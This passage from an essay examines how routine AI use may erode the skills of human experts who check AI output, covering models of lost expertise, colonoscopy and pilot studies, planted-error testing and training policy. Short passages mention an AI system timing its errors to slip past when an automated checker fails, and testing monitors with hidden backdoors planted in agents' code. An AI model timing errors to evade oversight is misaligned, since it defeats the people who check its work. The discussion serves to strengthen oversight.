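where T_m is the time people spend doing tasks that AI could learn, T_s is time spent in deliberate practice such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience disappears. In the long run, S settles at (T_m + T_s)/d. If AI takes over half of this work and practice and nothing replaces it, S eventually halves. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because juniors no longer do the work that would have made them experts.

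Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which existing experts help AI systems replace them by checking the systems' work. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction can become training data that makes the next contract cheaper to automate. Lawyers as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but a lawyer who refuses loses the fee to someone else. They treat this effect as an extension and leave it out of their core model.

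### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The core results follow from the formulas in a few lines. More computing power widens the range of tasks that firms automate, less experience narrows the range that people can afford to check, and extra practice widens it again. Catalini and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that automation reduces the time people spend doing the work, and cite falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs as support. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*. But the data they cite measure employment, not people's ability to check AI, and the model contains no estimate of how quickly that ability declines.

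The core model also takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. A shortage of experts therefore cannot raise their pay and attract more students, although this is the main way shortages are corrected in the models of career choice.

The model also assumes that checking doesn't build experience, since only doing the work or practising it adds to S. A radiologist who corrects AI reports presumably learns something from them. However, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI can erode the skills it requires, because people get fewer chances to look for evidence and reason through a problem. They cite research in which developers became so detached from the code they were reviewing that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. The model may therefore underestimate how much experience some kinds of checking build, while being roughly right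 about others.

S combines the number of experts with the skill of each, so the model also doesn't show how slowly the number changes. It has no training delay, so S starts to fall as soon as people practise less. If one-thirtieth of experience disappears each year, a 30% cut in practice lowers S by 8.5% within ten years, when the field of 100 experts would not yet have lost anyone. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months. In that time, having fewer juniors would make almost no difference, and nearly all of the growth in unchecked work would come from cheaper automation.

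Catalini and colleagues' most important assumption is that an AI checker shares many of the blind spots of the system it checks, so companies become more confident while errors get through. If AI checkers worked well, greater computing power would make checking cheaper too, and the gap might close.

Two papers give some reason to doubt AI checkers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that accurate checkers that use few resources and that a system cannot learn to fool exist only for formal domains, such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. In its simulation, a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose from 4,096 candidates and achieved only half the improvement that a perfect checker would have. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a more thorough AI checker that collects evidence for separate claims. Tasks took about ten times as long with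 it, and parts of the check still relied on the model's own judgement. But even a tenfold delay may be shorter than the wait for a human expert, and companies could reduce shared errors by using different models to do and check the work.

Clark (2026) criticized the paper's theory more broadly in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter about AI research. Clark took the paper's conclusions seriously but thought the economic theory seemed to be there "for the performance of theory" and wondered whether AI had written some of the text. The first criticism fairly describes the core results, which mostly restate the formulas, but this does not make them false.

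*Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, asks why a system capable enough to count as AGI would still need people to check it. AI may become capable before it becomes trustworthy, so people could be needed in the meantime, but nobody knows for how long. The post also argues that lawyers, doctors and engineers would risk their licences by approving unchecked work. This is a good point about radiology, but it does not apply to most software.

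*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck may be specifying what a new piece of work should do, rather than checking it. Someone would still have to do this even with a perfect automatic checker, because knowing whether an answer is right does not help with that. If so, a shortage of experts could still matter after AI has learned to check itself.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker experts

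Gan and Gan model skill more directly. They ask how much skill an organisation will pay to maintain when its staff and an automated checker look for the same errors. In their model the ability to tell faulty work from sound work, written d′, depends on three sources of evidence:

(d′)² = b + K + G

Here b is what people without special training can detect, K is now the extra skill of trained staff, and G is the checker's contribution. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, they detect an error with probability Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The organisation pays for practice and training and bears the full cost of missed errors. In the simulation, staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless they renew it.

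| Checker | Staff skill (K) | Errors detected with checker | When checker first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The three organisations reach these levels after the checker has worked for a long time. With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training.

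This follows from the formula. With the least informative checker, reducing skill (K) from 5.12 to 0.48 would lower detection from 86.8% to about 53%. With the most informative one, the same loss would lower it only from about 99.9% to 99.3%. Maintaining the skill is therefore worth a lot in the first case but very little in the second, as long as the checker keeps working. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it.

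The organisation with the best checker still does better overall. Over a long period that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. These averages assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. An attacker, or an AI system that can time its errors, would introduce them at the start of a failure, when the staff miss 78.5%.

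Staff can compensate by rejecting more work. If they wrongly reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. The organisation could also commit to always keeping enough skill to detect at least half of errors, which would add about 15% to its costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to keep that skill. If it bears 30% of the harm and uses the intermediate checker, it detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

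More reviewers would be a poor substitute for better ones. By the same formula, it would take seven or eight reviewers from the organisation with the best checker to match the unaided ability of one from the organisation with the least informative checker, even if the larger group made independent mistakes and combined their evidence perfectly.

Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the effect, not to match a real organisation. The effect depends on the checker substituting for skill, but some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. In the model, the checker can make skill more valuable when it is weak and staff are allowed to wrongly reject no more than about 2.3% of sound work. The figures for failures assume the staff know the checker has failed. If it fails to recognise a new kind of error and nobody notices, staff may keep relying on it.

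### A reserve of skill for when the checker fails

Retraining that begins when a checker fails cannot protect the decisions made before it takes effect. Gan and Gan therefore calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. The organisation has to get through four decisions: one at once and one in each of the next three periods. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so it meets the requirement only the first time. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with

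1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The skill level falls to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1. In general, the starting level must be at least K*/q^(L−1), where K* is the required skill, q is the share of skill that remains after each period, and L is the number of periods before new training helps.

A period can be a week or a year, and the answer is very sensitive to the delay. If each period were a year and replacements took ten years to train, the organisation would need to start with about 2.6 times the required skill. Few employers would pay for that much spare capacity. The rule also assumes that the failure lasts at least until the fourth decision, that staff do not regain skill by checking work themselves in the meantime, and that no outside help arrives. A shorter failure or a second checker would reduce the reserve needed, perhaps to zero.

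People already in training also reduce the starting level of skill an organisation needs. If they add 0.1 to the organisation's skill each period, they exactly replace what it loses, so a starting level of 1 is enough. An organisation with a steady supply of trainees can therefore manage with a much smaller reserve than one that has stopped recruiting. If training takes ten years, those trainees have to choose the profession long before anyone knows when the checker will fail.

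### Doctors and pilots who practise less

The best-known evidence that routine use of AI weakens skill is a colonoscopy study in which adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

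The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a seasonal change, a general trend or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. Doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggests that doctors may put less effort into their own decisions after AI arrives. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, which makes reduced effort or a change in patients more plausible. The cause matters because a doctor who has become less attentive may need only a reminder, while one who has lost skill needs practice. Other researchers have since reported that detection did not decline and that they found no sign of lost skill.

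The benefit of AI while it is running also seems modest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 procedures, in which doctors found adenomas 29.5% of the time with AI and 27.3% without it. AI mainly helped them find very small growths and did not significantly change how often they found advanced adenomas. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, other studies of everyday practice have also cast doubt on the promising results of earlier randomised trials. If the gain of 2.2 percentage points with AI and the Polish loss of 6 points without it were both real, AI would have to run in about 73% of procedures for the gain to offset the loss. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different doctors and patients.

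Gan and Gan review several studies of manual flying in aviation, where automation has been routine for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that recent flying was related to manual handling.

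Checking AI output probably depends more on thinking skills than on the kind of physical skill used to steer an aircraft. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review that found that cognitive skills and tasks demanding accuracy deteriorated faster without use than physical skills. Overseers might therefore lose their skills relatively quickly without practice, though few of the tasks in these studies resemble reading a scan or reviewing code.

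The studies of pilots cannot show that automation caused the differences. Pilots with more recent manual practice may fly different aircraft or routes, or may practise more because they are good at it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had little ability to determine how often pilots did so. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the advice had changed how much pilots practised or how skilled they were. Some regulators instead require a minimum amount of recent practice.

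Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could separate lost skill from other causes. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test each team without the tool. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too small, because the standard error of (d′)² would be about 0.8, roughly twice what the intermediate organisation would lose in one period without practice or training. A hospital or software company could therefore lose a good deal of skill before an ordinary staff test revealed it.

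### Fewer experts with more practice

If the whole Polish decline were real and happened everywhere, 100 experts working without AI would find about as many errors as 79 did before. The permanent cut in recruitment takes 31 years to have the same effect. Restoring lost skill would also be easier than replacing lost experts, at least among experts who once had the skill. Someone who has never learned to work without AI may need something much closer to full training.

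The number of experts and the skill of each can also move in opposite directions. Suppose AI handles the routine work and leaves 1,000 difficult cases a year for experts to judge unaided. If there are 100 experts, each gets ten cases, but if there are 70, each gets about 14. If recent practice matters as much as it seems to for pilots, the smaller group might be better at the work, although it would have less time for anything else. Trainees also need some of these cases. A field that recruits more people without having more cases for them to practise on may therefore gain experts without getting much better at finding errors.

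## Ways to maintain the supply of expert overseers

Experts who have lost skill can regain it faster than new experts can train, so measures that keep existing experts in practice should work sooner than anything aimed at students. Nuclear power and aviation, where automatic systems do much of the routine work, already require regular practice.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

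In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Subpart F—Licenses* covers people who operate American nuclear reactors, and *Pilot qualification* covers airline pilots.

| | Operators at nuclear power plants | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly |
| After a lapse | 40 supervised hours, including a tour of the plant and shift handovers | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure |
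| Regular test | Operating test every year, plus written exams | Under separate rules |

The operators' minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. They also rehearse events they may never face at work. Where a plant's design makes these events possible, operators practise a loss of coolant every year and the failure of an automatic control system every two years, often on a simulator.

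An operator could spend a whole shift watching automatic systems behave normally, and the pilot rule doesn't say how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand. Hours and landings therefore measure unaided practice imperfectly, so the operators' annual test matters. A rule that counted the hours people spend reviewing AI output would be even weaker, because a reviewer learns little about finding mistakes from a long run of correct reports. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules by requiring some checking without AI, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. The share of errors that people need to catch would determine the amount of practice.

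The main objection to practice rules is that reviewers would work more slowly during the ninth of the week they spend without AI, and few companies would volunteer for that if their competitors did not. The rules also do not bring new people into a profession.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports have long tested their security screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport, where the software inserted an image in 2.9% of bags.

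A score based on about 100 planted images had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences and the rest from chance. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about one person, such as compulsory retraining, testing experts recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Screeners with higher scores also did better when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, which was lower than their rate for planted images, perhaps because some planted images look artificial.

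Planted errors can also provide practice. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and with the airport system, screeners see more threats and learn at once whether they were right.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people checking an AI system. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed the system's scores for educational videos, after the researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. By Gan and Gan's formula, people of the same ability who objected to only 5% of sound scores would catch about 30% of the planted errors. The 44% figure is low, because the errors were large and a careful viewer could have confirmed each one from the video.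 However, the study had only 26 valid planted errors.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes similar tests inside AI companies. A tester would plant faults in AI agents' work, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

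Such a test may need far more reviews than companies now do. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week. If 2.9% of those contained planted faults, as at the airport, the whole team would need more than a year to see 100 transcripts with planted faults. Planting faults in many more transcripts would speed up the test, but reviewers might realise they were being tested and read more carefully than usual.

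Planted errors also measure only how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so reviewers could score well and still miss a new kind. Someone has to keep making new test cases. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but screeners' scores still rose so high that the test no longer distinguished between them as well. A good test must also count false alarms, which the airport data did not include, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

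### Help with a task and help with learning

AI might increase the supply of experts by shortening their training. In the earlier example of a field of 100 experts, people train for ten years and work for 30. If training took seven years and people retired at the same age, each would work for 33 years, and a permanent 30% cut in recruitment would eventually leave 77 experts instead of 70. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) reports a much more hopeful view, based on Catalini's work, that AI could compress years of work experience into months. Experiments so far give mixed results and cover only hours or weeks of learning.

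In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that overseers of AI-written code especially need. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to encountering errors and fixing them on their own.

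Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
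| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learned more may simply have been keener to learn.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a fifth of this gain may have come from students who broke the rules during the test. On a surprise test a week later, in which nobody broke the rules, the gain was 3.9 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold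 for statistical significance.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Contractor and Reyes explain their result with a model in which students learn from both reading and writing. An AI tutor can answer questions, so students learn more from each hour of reading. But if AI writes the essay, students can hand in a good one without understanding the subject, so they put less effort into both reading and writing. Most of the AI users in this experiment worked with the AI rather than having it write the whole essay. The few who had it write the essay, perhaps seven students, submitted much better work than students without AI, but their advantage had gone a week later, when they had to write alone.

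A trainee's AI-assisted work is poor evidence of what the trainee has learned. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people with more structured help. When they later maintained software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the group with more structured help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work. The harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

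Better tools might prevent much of this harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from simply taking answers, for example with a tutor that withheld them. Later test scores rose in four of the six. Leaving the choice to trainees seems riskier, because they may misjudge what helps them. Students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

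AI may also teach established experts more than beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. If that holds elsewhere, AI would be better at maintaining existing experts' skills than at replacing the training lost with junior jobs.

Simulated cases can replace some of the practice that automation removes. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. For example, a radiology trainee could read hundreds of old scans of a rare tumour in a month, without AI, and learn the true diagnosis after each one. But someone has to choose the cases, and a collection of cases with known diagnoses may not prepare trainees for the full range of patients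 they will meet.

### Grading work for AI companies

AI companies create some demand for experts by hiring specialists to grade answers and write training data. This gives qualified doctors and programmers another way to earn money from their skills. But a student who would qualify in 2036 has to guess whether such work will still exist. The codifier's curse is a reason for doubt, since today's corrections may make graders unnecessary for later systems. High pay for graders now could therefore attract few new trainees.

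Whether grading AI outputs builds expertise probably depends on feedback. A physician who grades an AI system's diagnosis but never hears what happened to the patient gets practice without correction. Companies could mix in cases with known outcomes and tell graders how they did, as airports do with screeners. The results would also help companies identify their best graders.

Employers may turn out to want graders with a degree in any subject. In that case, the prospect of grading work would give students no reason to spend ten years learning a particular one. Contractor and Reyes, for example, used an online platform to recruit 309 people with a master's degree or doctorate to mark essays on gene editing, blockchain and carbon capture. They also had an AI model mark the essays, partly because the recruits might know little about these subjects.

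Grading also takes experts away from other work. If 100 experts each spent a tenth of their time on it, their field would have the equivalent of ten fewer experts treating patients, serving clients and teaching. The permanent cut in recruitment takes twenty years to reduce the number of experts by ten.

### Paying for training places

Grants could help where firms avoid training because their rivals would get much of the benefit. In the earlier example of a software firm, AI turned a gain of $90,000 per trainee into a loss of $10,000, while firms as a group still gained $70,000. A grant slightly above $10,000 per trainee would make training profitable again. A levy on the whole industry could pay for it, so firms that hire engineers trained elsewhere would share the cost.

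Firms would also claim the grant for people they would have trained anyway. Suppose firms would fill 80 places without a grant and 100 with one. At $10,000 each, the grants cost $1 million and add 20 places, or $50,000 per extra place. If they would have filled 90 without it, each extra place costs $100,000, which is more than firms as a group gain from that place.

Funding more training places does little if applicants are scarce. American radiology fellowships already have more places than applicants, so funding more places would not by itself produce more subspecialists. Adding residency places, however, has increased the number of radiologists in training.

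Governments could instead require firms to keep a minimum number of junior posts. This would protect jobs more reliably than it would protect learning, because a firm could comply by hiring juniors to pass on AI output they do not understand. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides based on the paper by Catalini and colleagues, Jane Wu (2026) proposes "supervised verification apprenticeships" and practice on synthetic cases. If checking AI output builds no experience, as that paper's model assumes, apprentices would need to do much of the work themselves before checking could become their main job. Wu reports no trial of these apprenticeships in the slides, so their cost and their effect on skill are unknown.

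### Legal duties to have competent overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they can cope when an automated part fails.

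Article 14 mainly creates work for people who design systems. Article 26 could create demand for experts, but this depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret "necessary". Under a loose interpretation, a hospital might comply by briefly training an existing employee and giving them an approval button. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

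In the United States, Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. This rule creates firmer demand for experts, because a physician's licence takes years of training. But if AI lets each radiologist sign twice as many reports, the same number of scans will require half as many radiologists. It is also impossible to tell from a signature how carefully the radiologist looked at the scan.

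Planted errors could help regulators tell whether staff assess AI agents' proposals or just sign them off. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies report how often responsible staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents when a decision is reserved for people.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits will create paid work for people outside the companies, but probably not enough to affect many students' career choices. If ten developers each needed 20 auditors for three months a year, that would be 50 full-time jobs. The audits would need software experts if they tested whether a company's reviewers can find a hidden fault in code, but checking whether the company followed its written procedures would mostly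 require people who know how to audit.

Liability is a less direct way to create demand for expert overseers. Both Wu and MIT Sloan's account of Catalini's work favour making companies pay for the harm that unchecked AI causes. A company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to hire people who can catch them, not just people who sign off on the work. This incentive is weaker when victims cannot trace the harm, as when a patient never learns that a mistranslated leaflet caused an illness.

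### Waiting for shortages to show in wages

A government could also wait to act until rising pay indicates a shortage. If fear of automation keeps too many people out of a profession, the resulting increase in pay, or obsolescence rent, should attract some of them back. American computer science enrolment recovered from its collapse in the 2000s and later set records. Governments may also misjudge AI, and training places funded in 2026 could prepare people for work that has disappeared by the time they qualify. Waiting will have saved money if AI learns to check its own work reliably.

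Waiting to restore recruitment does more harm when training takes longer. In the field of 100 experts, suppose higher pay restores recruitment 15 years after the 30% cut, when the field is five experts short. The smaller groups already in training keep qualifying for another ten years, so the shortage grows to 15. Unless recruitment rises above its original level, the field does not return to 100 experts until 55 years after the cut. If training took two years, the same five-expert shortage would grow only to seven.

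Pay may also stay low even when human checkers are scarce, as the low rates for correcting machine translations suggest. If a good automated checker has reduced what employers will pay for human skill, a shortage of skilled people would become visible only when the automated checker failed.

Waiting is most reasonable where training is short and mistakes show up quickly, as in much of web design. It is riskier in radiology, where neither is true. A hospital that waits could still test its radiologists with planted errors. If they caught fewer each year when working without AI, the hospital would know they were losing skill long before the loss showed up in pay.
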